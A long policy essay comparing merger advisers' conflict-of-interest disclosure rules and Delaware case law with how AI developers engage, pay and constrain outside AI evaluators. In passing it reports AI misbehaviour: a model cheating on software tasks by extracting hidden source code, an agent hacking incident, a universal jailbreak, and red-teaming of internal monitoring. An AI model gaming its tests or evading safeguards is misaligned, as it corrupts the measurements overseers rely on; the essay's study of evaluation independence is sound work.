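| Who must disclose | The bank | The company |
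| Relationships covered | With any party to the deal | With the company being bought and its affiliates |
| Period | Past two years, and work both sides contemplate | The same |
| Amounts of pay | Not required | Required |
| How the client chose the adviser | Not covered | Required |
| Client's instructions and limits on the work | Not covered | Required |
| Whether the adviser verified the client's information | Required | No separate requirement |

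The two rules leave a gap when the merging companies are unrelated. Rule 5150 requires the selling company's bank to disclose its ties to the buyer, but not how much the buyer paid it. Item 1015 requires amounts, but only for ties to the company being bought and its affiliates, which don't include an unrelated buyer. Shareholders might therefore learn that their bank has worked for the buyer without learning whether it earned $1 million or $100 million.

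### How Delaware courts fill the gaps

Directors of a Delaware company who ask shareholders to vote must disclose all material information within the board's control. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. In *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*, Valihura (2015) explained for the Delaware Supreme Court that a shareholder who sues must show that a fact is material, but need not show that it would have changed anyone's vote. If the directors disclose part of a subject, they must give a fair account of the rest.

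This standard can cover conflicts that nobody thought to list, but directors may not know exactly what it requires until a judge rules.

The sale of Atheros to Qualcomm shows that the duty to disclose can go well beyond FINRA's Rule 5150. Atheros told shareholders in its proxy statement that its bank, Qatalyst, would receive a customary fee, with a portion due for the opinion and "a substantial portion" due on completion. This disclosed that the fee was contingent, which is all the rule requires on the point. But the fee was $24 million, according to Motley Rice's *Shareholder Vote Rescheduled to March 18, 2011*, and Qatalyst would receive only about $500,000 of it if the deal failed.

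Vice Chancellor Noble of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, wrote in the Atheros opinion that about 98% of the bank's fee depended on the deal closing, which went beyond the common understanding of a "substantial" share. Atheros argued that no particular percentage triggers a duty to say more. Noble agreed and declined to set a threshold, but held that shareholders needed to know that the bank would earn nearly fifty times as much if the deal closed.

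Atheros also argued that it had settled the fee only days before signing the merger agreement, when the deal was unlikely to fail. The judge thought the late agreement made disclosure more important, because the bank's incentive would last until closing and events in the meantime might require it to do more work. He ordered Atheros to disclose the amount of the fee as well as the contingent share, without deciding whether every company must do so. The company also had to tell shareholders when its chief executive, who was negotiating the price, learned that Qualcomm meant to employ him.

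Three days before the vote was due, the court put it on hold until Atheros made these disclosures. The company held the vote on March 18 instead of March 7. The judge did not find that Qatalyst had done anything wrong, and he thought the board had run a sound sale process.

The judge was much less receptive to complaints about the valuation itself. The shareholders argued that Qatalyst should have used Atheros's internal forecasts, which they said would have given a value of $64 a share instead of the $45 price. Qatalyst had used analysts' forecasts because they were easier to compare with the data from other mergers. The judge treated this as a disagreement about method, which he held cannot support a disclosure claim. Under Delaware law, shareholders can therefore learn about a bank's incentives more easily than about how those incentives affected its work. The bias that Shaffer found in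 discount rates would usually not support a disclosure claim, provided that the company accurately reported the rates the bank had used.

### Banks that keep their interests from the board

Directors cannot disclose a conflict they don't know about. In two important cases, the selling company's bank wanted to earn a second fee by helping to finance the buyer, and hid what it was doing from its client.

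The first concerned Del Monte Foods, which agreed in November 2010 to a $5.3 billion buyout led by the private equity firm KKR. Barclays advised Del Monte. Laster (2011) recounts in *In re Del Monte Foods Company Shareholders Litigation* that a Barclays banker had been pitching Del Monte to KKR and other private equity firms before Del Monte hired the bank. In an internal memo from January 2010, Barclays stated that it would seek to help finance the purchase. Barclays did not tell Del Monte's board about the pitches or the financing plan.

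The board ended the first sale process in March 2010, after receiving five expressions of interest. Vestar's was the highest, at $17 to $17.50 a share, and KKR had offered $17. Each bidder had signed an agreement not to discuss a joint bid without Del Monte's written permission. In September, Barclays brought Vestar and KKR together without telling Del Monte. KKR was among Barclays' more important clients and had paid it over $66 million in two years.

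Later, while Barclays was supposed to be negotiating the price with KKR, it asked KKR for a third of the financing work. KKR agreed, and Del Monte's board then approved. Barclays could now expect to earn slightly more from financing the buyer than from advising the seller. Del Monte did not need Barclays's loan to complete the deal, and it had to spend another $3 million on a fairness opinion from a second bank.

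Vice Chancellor Laster held that the shareholders could probably show that the directors had breached their duties by failing to supervise Barclays, and that KKR had aided the breach. He thought the directors had acted in good faith and would be very unlikely to owe damages, but he gave no such reassurance to those who had aided them.

Del Monte had already published an extensive supplement to its proxy statement, but the damage to the bidding remained, so more disclosure would not have been an adequate remedy. The judge delayed the vote for 20 days and, for that period, suspended terms that discouraged rival offers, including KKR's right to match them and the fee Del Monte would owe if it accepted one.

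Rule 5150 would have been a poor safeguard here. When a bank writes its opinion, it must disclose any financing role the buyer has accepted, because that is a paid relationship. But in January 2010 Barclays only hoped to provide the financing, so the role was not yet mutually understood. The conflict had shaped the choice of bidders months before the bank had any duty under the rule.

The second case led to damages. RBC Capital Markets was advising Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, on its sale while a competitor, Emergency Medical Services (EMS), was also for sale. RBC hoped that advising Rural/Metro would help it win work financing the bidders for EMS. Richards, Layton & Finger's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* puts the possible fees from the two deals at $60.1 million. RBC did not tell the directors in charge of Rural/Metro's sale that running the two sales at the same time would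 help it pursue the EMS financing work. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to sell financing to Warburg Pincus, which eventually bought Rural/Metro, and did not disclose that either.

Warburg paid $17.25 a share, and both RBC and a second adviser, Moelis, gave fairness opinions. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld damages of $4.17 a share, which implies a value of $21.42. It also upheld the finding that the proxy statement contained false information about RBC's valuation. RBC had to pay more than it had hoped to earn from both deals. The law firm Wilson Sonsini put the amount at more than $75 million, or 83% of the shareholders' losses.

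The court held that the directors had breached their duty of care and that RBC had knowingly aided the breach. Directors may agree to some conflicts, but they must stay reasonably informed about them and should require their bank to keep disclosing anything that might affect the sale. They do not have to investigate the bank continually. The board's consent to a conflict does not permit the bank to act against its client.

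Few banks are likely to face such a judgment. Clifford Chance's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Damages Award Against Target Company's Banker* (2015) explains that shareholders must prove the bank knowingly took part in the wrongdoing, which is normally difficult. A bank isn't liable merely for failing to stop the directors from breaching their duties. In the earlier formula, the case sharply raises L for a bank that deceives its client, but it does much less to deter a bank that discloses its fee and then approves a mediocre price.

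### The 2024 rulings on advisers' ties to the buyer

Two later cases concerned buyouts involving a controlling shareholder. Such a buyer may be able to dominate the board, so courts ordinarily examine whether the deal was entirely fair. A company can avoid that examination, and usually have a lawsuit dismissed early, if it meets a test known as MFW, after a 2014 decision. According to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Supreme Court Provides M&A Disclosure Guidance*, the deal must depend from the outset on approval by a committee of independent directors and by a majority of the minority shareholders, whose vote must be uncoerced and fully informed. If the company conceals a material conflict, the vote is not fully informed and the company loses the protection of MFW.

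In *City of Dearborn v. Brookfield*, the controlling shareholder, Brookfield Asset Management, had bought the rest of the energy company TerraForm Power for $3.3 billion. Pappas (2024) reported in *Del. Justices Undo Toss Of Brookfield-TerraForm Merger Suit* that the committee's advisers were the bank Morgan Stanley and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Shareholders alleged that Morgan Stanley had about $470 million invested in Brookfield, and that Kirkland had worked, and was still working, for Brookfield affiliates. The proxy statement had disclosed neither.

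The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed in March 2024 and sent the case back. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conflicts and the omissions about management fees were material (Sherry, 2024, *Chancery erred in applying MFW framework to cleanse merger*). It agreed with the lower court that the shareholders had no valid claim of coercion. Morgan Stanley's investment was neither a success fee nor pay for past work, so a rule covering only those payments would not have required its disclosure. The ruling also covered Kirkland, a law firm, which writes no fairness opinions and is not subject to Rule 5150.

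The Supreme Court decided *City of Sarasota v. Inovalon* five weeks later. A group of investors led by Nordic Capital had joined Inovalon's founder and controlling shareholder in buying the healthcare software company. The board had first agreed to $44 a share. Nordic then told the board it could not finance the purchase at that price and offered $40.50, and they settled on $41, according to *Inovalon Holdings, Inc*, a page by KTMC, a law firm for the shareholders.

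J.P. Morgan was the lead adviser to the committee of independent directors, and Evercore was the second. McCormick (2025), in *City of Sarasota Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Inovalon Holdings Inc*, lists what the Supreme Court found missing from the proxy statement:

- Evercore was working for Nordic and for Insight, another member of the group, at the same time as it was advising the committee. The company had told shareholders only that Evercore "may" provide services to them in future.
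- J.P. Morgan also had current work for members of the group. The company called its pay for this "customary compensation" and did not disclose the amount.
- J.P. Morgan had received more than $400 million from members of the group in the previous two years. The company disclosed $15.2 million from Nordic, which was less than 4% of the total.

The company also appeared to have overstated Evercore's part in looking for other buyers. According to the committee's minutes, J.P. Morgan did that work. This mattered because a second adviser with an active role could have offset some of J.P. Morgan's conflicts.

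The Supreme Court held that the vote was not fully informed and sent the case back. In June 2025, Chancellor McCormick allowed claims against the three committee members to continue. Companies can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so the shareholders needed to allege that the omissions were deliberate. The banks had told the committee about conflicts that the company then left out of the proxy statement. The company had disclosed one bank's work for the buying group but not the other's, which suggested to McCormick that the directors knew such work was material.

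The directors objected that the trial court had at first found nothing material missing. McCormick called this a fair question but was bound by the Supreme Court's ruling. Her decision does not establish that the directors acted in bad faith, because at this stage the shareholders had to show only that their account was reasonably conceivable. KTMC describes the case as moving into discovery and preparation for trial.

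Compared with RBC and Barclays, the banks in Inovalon seem to have been fairly open with their client. The information reached the committee but went no further. A disclosure rule requiring advisers to inform only their clients would have allowed this.

Under Delaware's Senate Bill 21, enacted in March 2025, approval by either an independent committee or an informed shareholder vote is now enough to protect most deals with a controlling shareholder from a fairness review. A going-private deal still needs both. Concealing an adviser's conflict can therefore still strip a buyout like Inovalon's of this protection, but it may matter less in other transactions, where a company can rely on its committee alone. The change does not apply to lawsuits already pending on February 17, 2025, including the Dearborn and Inovalon cases.

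### What makes the rules enforceable

These rules depend on institutions that AI evaluation may not have, so a disclosure rule for evaluators could use the same wording and still be less effective.

FINRA's members need its permission to do business as brokers, and it can fine, suspend or expel a member bank that leaves out a required disclosure. These powers matter particularly for paragraph (b), because shareholders never see the bank's internal procedures and could hardly enforce them.

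The shareholder vote sets a deadline for a court to act. In Atheros, the judge explained that awarding damages later is an imprecise remedy for missing information, whereas a court can delay the vote until shareholders have what they need. The process can also be quick and cheap. He ruled three days after the parties finished submitting arguments and required the shareholders to post a bond of only $25,000. A company that wants to close its deal on time therefore has a strong reason to correct its proxy statement before a judge orders it to, as Electronic Arts did.

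Shareholders also have standing, the legal right to sue over an alleged wrong that affects them, because they own the shares and vote on the deal. Large investors such as pension funds can sue on behalf of all shareholders, and their lawyers collect a fee if they win something of value.

That fee pays for enforcement, but it also attracts weak suits. In a case over Danfoss's offer for the minority shares of Sauer-Danfoss, the law firms sought $750,000 for prompting twelve extra disclosures. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that eleven of the disclosures could not support a fee, and noted that the firms had not litigated the case after filing it. Companies can therefore face pressure to publish details that help nobody. A serious conflict may still stay hidden if no one has a reason to suspect it.

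Standing is still valuable because it gives shareholders access to evidence. The Inovalon plaintiffs could compare the proxy statement with the committee's minutes. Senate Bill 21 has since narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Those documents would not have been enough in Del Monte, because the board did not know what Barclays had planned. The directors learned of it only after shareholders sued and their lawyers obtained the bank's internal documents and questioned its bankers under oath.

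## How AI developers engage and pay evaluators

AI developers do not send out proxy statements about their evaluations, so most of what outsiders know about evaluators' contracts and pay comes from what developers and evaluators choose to publish. OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing is especially useful because it includes excerpts from the company's contracts.

### Choosing an evaluator and setting the scope

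The developer usually decides whether and when to bring in an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers fitting the timing and depth of outside work to the risk, the model's planned use and the evaluator's skills. For a model far from any safety threshold, it suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own tests may be enough. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, complained in January 2026 that nobody was forcing companies to use outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

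Developers have few evaluators to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many of them concentrate on one kind of risk. Evaluators also have few potential clients, so one that loses a developer's goodwill cannot easily find another client.

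The two sides then agree on what the evaluator will examine. In August 2026 three METR researchers published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' messages to each other. But the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This was a significant omission, because OpenAI's own analysis had found rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible. When a company commissions a fairness opinion, Item 1015 requires it to disclose any such limits on the adviser's investigation.

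### What the contract keeps confidential

OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. According to published excerpts, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication that reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information. It must also get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing anything.

The definition of confidential information covers what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement".

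A fee is normally one of an agreement's terms, so an evaluator would seem to need OpenAI's permission to write "OpenAI paid us $200,000 for this work" in its report, even if everything else in the report were already public. The same would probably apply to the value of any free credits. The definition exempts information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator. OpenAI has said publicly that it offers to pay all its assessors, so an evaluator could repeat that general policy but not reveal what OpenAI paid it.

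The restriction may be looser in practice. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ, and OpenAI can always give permission. METR says publicly that it takes no money from AI companies, and the research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a client. But an evaluator that needs its client's consent to disclose a conflict cannot confidently promise readers that it will.

Another excerpt, which uses different names for the parties and may come from a different type of contract, is more permissive. Most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, and it allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. An evaluator bound by such a clause could publish its fee if a statute required it to, but the exception would not cover publishing the fee to meet a voluntary standard. Merger advisers rarely face this difficulty with Item 1015, because it requires the client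 itself to disclose what it paid.

The excerpts also restrict what evaluators can reveal about the model. OpenAI treats the outputs of any version or snapshot as confidential if it has not released that version by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Evaluators often test early versions, or versions without safeguards, so even after the finished model launches, they may still need permission to describe their results for as long as OpenAI keeps the tested version private.

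### Access and testing

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are public or ready for release. It provides deeper access, such as a model that will answer harmful requests, when it considers this necessary for the test.

OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to run their tests. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks those who measure the abilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's coding agent. The company also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from a model. This is sensible because a model with poor tools can look much weaker than it is, but it means the developer helps design the test of its own product.

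*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a developer's internal safeguards are adequate. Two pilots in 2026 gave evaluators more access. In one, METR received the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Apollo Research announced in November that six evaluators had spent four months on the other, a pilot with OpenAI that covered training, evaluations and internal use of its models.

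Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they test a model through the developer's service, the developer can read the questions and could train later models to answer them. MINT Research describes how Google and AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage co-founded to promote audits of AI developers, tried to prevent this in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The questions and the model went into a sealed part of a Google computer in encrypted form. Each side had to approve the code before it ran, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The protection was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped verify that the machine was secure.

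AVERI took no payment for the test. It gave Google a confidential report, and the two organizations published their method for testing a model privately but did not publish a safety score.

### Review and publication

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These checks are reasonable, but the right to approve a report also lets OpenAI block it. OpenAI names three reports that evaluators published after its review, including METR's report on GPT-5. It does not say whether it has ever refused approval or what changes it has asked for.

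METR's pilot with the four developers gave them less control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike in some earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor changes in response to their comments. But the companies kept two other powers:

- A company could leave the pilot without any public notice, at any time before it approved the use of its private information.
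- It could have METR remove or anonymise private information about it. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR disclosed how the companies influenced the report. It said that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. It takes no money from these companies, which suggests that an evaluator's need for future access can affect its choices even when they don't pay it.

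An evaluator on good terms with a developer can still criticize it strongly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

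OpenAI's 2026 playbook lists details that evaluation reports should include, such as the claim under test, the model version and the computing budget. The list does not include who paid for the evaluation.

### Who takes money from developers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It can pay in cash, free use of its models, or both, and it promises that no payment is "ever contingent on the results". In the formula for banks, this makes S, the success fee, zero but does not remove R, the prospect of future business.

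Evaluators disagree about whether to accept such offers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. Neither does AVERI, whose first donors Brundage listed in *The Launch of AVERI*. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and consulting, also charges developers, under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*. So does Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, as it explains in *Funders*.

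| Evaluator | Cash from AI developers | Other income | A limit it sets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Mostly donations | No donations from employees of leading AI companies |
| AVERI | None | Donations | No cash from executives of leading AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market value | Investors and some philanthropy | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
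| FAR.AI | Fees, at market rates where practical | Mostly philanthropy | Developers provide at most 10% of its revenue |
| Epoch AI | Fees, at least at consultants' rates | Mostly grants and donations | Discloses industry sponsorship and data access |

Evaluators have reasonable grounds for charging. Donors who cover the cost of testing a company's product are subsidising the company, and FAR.AI and Epoch both say they charge partly to avoid this. Apollo adds that evaluators need fair pay if the field is to grow. METR thinks independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. A policy of taking no company money is also easy for readers to understand, and it does not require them to trust any conditions on accepting it.

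FAR.AI's cap is an appealing compromise. If every developer stopped hiring it, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income, so it could risk displeasing any of them. It also says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. But a cap only works for an organisation with plenty of other income. Tech Policy Press points out that many evaluators are small and could come to depend on regular contracts from a single AI company. To meet a 10% cap, an evaluator that earns 80% of its income from developers would have to find many new donors or give up most of its work.

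Apollo's position became more complicated in January 2026, when it announced that it was changing from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that it had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo is the first of these directors, and Apollo will add the second seat only when the board grows.

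Apollo planned to sell its new business's products first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, so it could evaluate a developer that is also a customer. In its published norms, Apollo rules out grants and investments from organisations it evaluates but does not mention product sales. Rule 5150 would require a bank to disclose a comparable relationship if it was material.

Individual staff may also have a financial stake in a developer. Evaluators recruit from AI companies, and Tech Policy Press notes that people who leave those companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has proposed a standard that also covers recusal and contingent pay, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

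Donations can also create conflicts of interest. METR refuses money from employees of leading AI companies, but AVERI accepts it from those who are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "would love to see more accountability", though some may also own shares in their employers. Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and wants audits to check compliance with the standards it writes. A foundation that donates because it thinks AI is dangerous might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. AVERI limits any one donor's influence by ensuring, or at least reporting, that none provides most of its funding.

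### Free use of models

An evaluator that refuses cash may still receive something valuable. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from developers, tokens being the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. When AVERI launched, it had offers of free credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and Microsoft has since offered them too. Neither organisation states what this support is worth.

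The amount of free use a developer grants can also affect the result of a test. OpenAI's playbook cites an experiment by the UK's AISI in which AI models tried to carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. An evaluator with credits for only 10 million tokens would have reported a less capable model. A developer could therefore get a more reassuring result by granting fewer credits, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Readers can use the size of the allowance to assess the quality of the test as well as the evaluator's finances.

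METR's record suggests how much access matters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. METR could presumably test any company's released models by paying the normal price, and it says it occasionally does such work without the developer's involvement. But it would not then get early versions of the models or the private information that made its 2026 pilot possible.

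### What is known about other developers

OpenAI has stated a general policy on paying evaluators. For other developers, some details are on the evaluators' pages. METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to its client list, Epoch worked for Anthropic in 2024 on a small pilot for a new benchmark, and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Google DeepMind also engaged Epoch in 2026 to test an AI system for mathematicians.

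Entries like these show that a relationship existed, but not how much the developer paid or whether it attached any conditions. They may also be incomplete, since Epoch sometimes omits engagements worth less than $30,000. FAR.AI promises to disclose when paid consulting has informed its research, but its confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models. METR's confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with developers, and assigns each piece of information to one of six levels, from public to highly restricted. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer supplied it.

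### Government evaluators

A government institute does not need a developer's fee. The UK's AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Governments also pay private evaluators. AISI helps fund METR, and Apollo Research has developed tests for deception under contract to AISI. METR and Epoch have both done paid technical work for the EU's AI Office.

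A publicly funded evaluator can be independent enough to report a serious flaw and still lack the access to check the fix, as the release of GPT-5.5 showed. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that got the model to help with every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly verify the final version's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so readers had to rely on OpenAI's word that the flaw was gone.

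### A study of 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards from leading developers. The researchers matched each evaluation to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders.

Developers themselves did 68% of the evaluations reported in the system cards, leaving about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card on average. The same outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped assess. Funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than the researchers would expect from chance.

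The evaluators' own pages show the same overlap. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports both AVERI and Epoch and has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has donated to both AVERI and METR. Shared funders can therefore leave two evaluators not fully independent of each other, even when both are independent of the developer.

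The study could include only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss confidential fees, and developer funding is probably more common than the data suggest. It also relied on system cards, which developers write, so it would miss any outside evaluation that a developer chose not to mention. A simple count gives a short set of test questions the same weight as a long investigation. The mapping, which the researchers call preliminary, describes who funds evaluators but not whether those who take developers' money reach more favorable conclusions.

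### The FrontierMath case

Epoch's contract with OpenAI delayed disclosure that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, with hundreds of difficult mathematics questions that Epoch kept unpublished. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without revealing the funding. It disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

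Critics objected, partly because Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check results independently.

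None of this proves that OpenAI's money or access inflated o3's score. But anyone who read about the benchmark in November had good reason to think that no AI company had a stake in it. A disclosure rule copied from Rule 5150 would have revealed the paid relationship, but perhaps not OpenAI's access to the problems, which was arguably more important for judging the score.

Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Its funding page lists OpenAI's support for developing FrontierMath and two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. The page gives dollar amounts for nearly all of Epoch's large donations, but not for its work for OpenAI or any other client.

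## Why an evaluation has no single outcome to attach a fee to

FINRA requires a bank to disclose whether any of its pay depends on the deal closing. An evaluator working under OpenAI's payment policy could truthfully answer no to the equivalent question, but readers would learn little from that. A success fee has to be tied to an event that both sides can recognise. A merger provides one because the deal either closes or doesn't, but most evaluations have no comparable event.

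### One closing, many findings

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the work measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score the cheating, and the choice changed the result enormously:

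| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. If a contract had promised a bonus for a time horizon below 24 hours, the evaluator's choice of scoring rule could have determined whether it earned the bonus.

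A review can also be favourable and unfavourable at once, which makes it hard to define the success that would trigger a fee. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Of the five claims METR graded, it found significant problems in the reasoning for three but agreed with four, including the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed on the report's original evidence alone.

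The thing under evaluation also keeps changing, whereas the price in a merger agreement changes only if the parties amend the agreement. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system, in a particular use and under stated conditions, so an updated model would need a new assessment. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer's safety case can also change during a review. METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on the same day, one covering Anthropic's report as it stood and the other allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version contained two fewer criticisms.

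Fairness opinions also have the advantage of a common unit. Bankers argue about discount rates and comparable companies, but their methods all produce a value in dollars, and a seller's shareholders generally want a higher one. Evaluators report hours, success rates, experts' scores and written judgments, with no agreed way to combine them into a measure of safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state their criteria for passing or failing.

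The lack of a unit also makes bias harder to detect. Shaffer could estimate what discount rate a bank should have used and measure how far the bank departed from it. A researcher who suspected an evaluator of leniency would have no similar benchmark for what the evaluator should have found.

### What remains when no pay depends on the results

For most evaluators, a ban on contingent pay changes little. They still want the next contract, early access to the next model, free credits and permission to publish. If any of these depends on how the developer reacts to the findings, the evaluator has a contingent reward, though it isn't in any contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a ban on result-based pay but considers it insufficient for this reason.

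Evaluators also work for the same client more often than banks do. A company that has been sold rarely needs another sale adviser, so the bank can hope for future work mainly from the buyer and the managers. A developer returns with a new model within months. Of the 12 reports that METR lists as partnerships with developers, nine cover OpenAI models, and three of those nine appeared between April and November 2025.

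An invented case shows how large the implicit contingency can be. An evaluator earns $2 million of its $5 million annual revenue from one developer. The developer pays $300,000 for a report on its new model, whatever the report concludes. The evaluator believes it has a 10% chance of losing this client if the report is mild and a 30% chance if it is harsh. Because a harsh report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing $2 million a year, its expected cost is $400,000 a year, which is more than the fee.

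The evaluator has roughly the same incentive as if its contract imposed a $400,000 fine for harsh findings. Yet it could truthfully tell readers that none of its pay depended on the results. A reader who knew only about the $300,000 fee would underestimate the evaluator's stake in keeping the developer happy.

The result depends on the assumptions. If a harsh report added 15 percentage points to the risk instead of 20, the expected loss would equal the fee. Revenue also overstates the loss, because the evaluator could cut some costs if the client left. If it saved $1.5 million a year on staff and computing, the expected loss would be $100,000. But the loss could be larger, because a developer that leaves may stay away for several years and may withdraw early access and free credits.

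The cost also depends heavily on the developer's share of the evaluator's income, which is 40% here. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, independence rules in other professions typically treat a client as a concern when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If the developer provided 10% of the evaluator's revenue, or $500,000, the same increase in risk would cost the evaluator $100,000 a year.

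Concern for reputation gives the evaluator a reason to avoid writing a soft report. Suppose a soft report has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that costs the evaluator the other $3 million of its annual revenue. The expected loss is $150,000, well below the $400,000 loss from offending the client. The chance of a scandal would have to exceed about 13% for the harsh report to be the better choice financially.

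Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows how a financial auditor can depend on a client. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how the consulting work and Andersen's wish to satisfy its client compromised its objectivity. Andersen had a reason to keep Enron happy even without a bonus for a clean audit.

It is unclear how often an AI evaluator loses a client over a critical report. METR's experience is fairly encouraging. Its list of publications shows that it tested another Anthropic model before release in September 2026, four months after it published the critical review, and then reviewed two more sections of Anthropic's risk reporting. OpenAI also let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring, in work published after the report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

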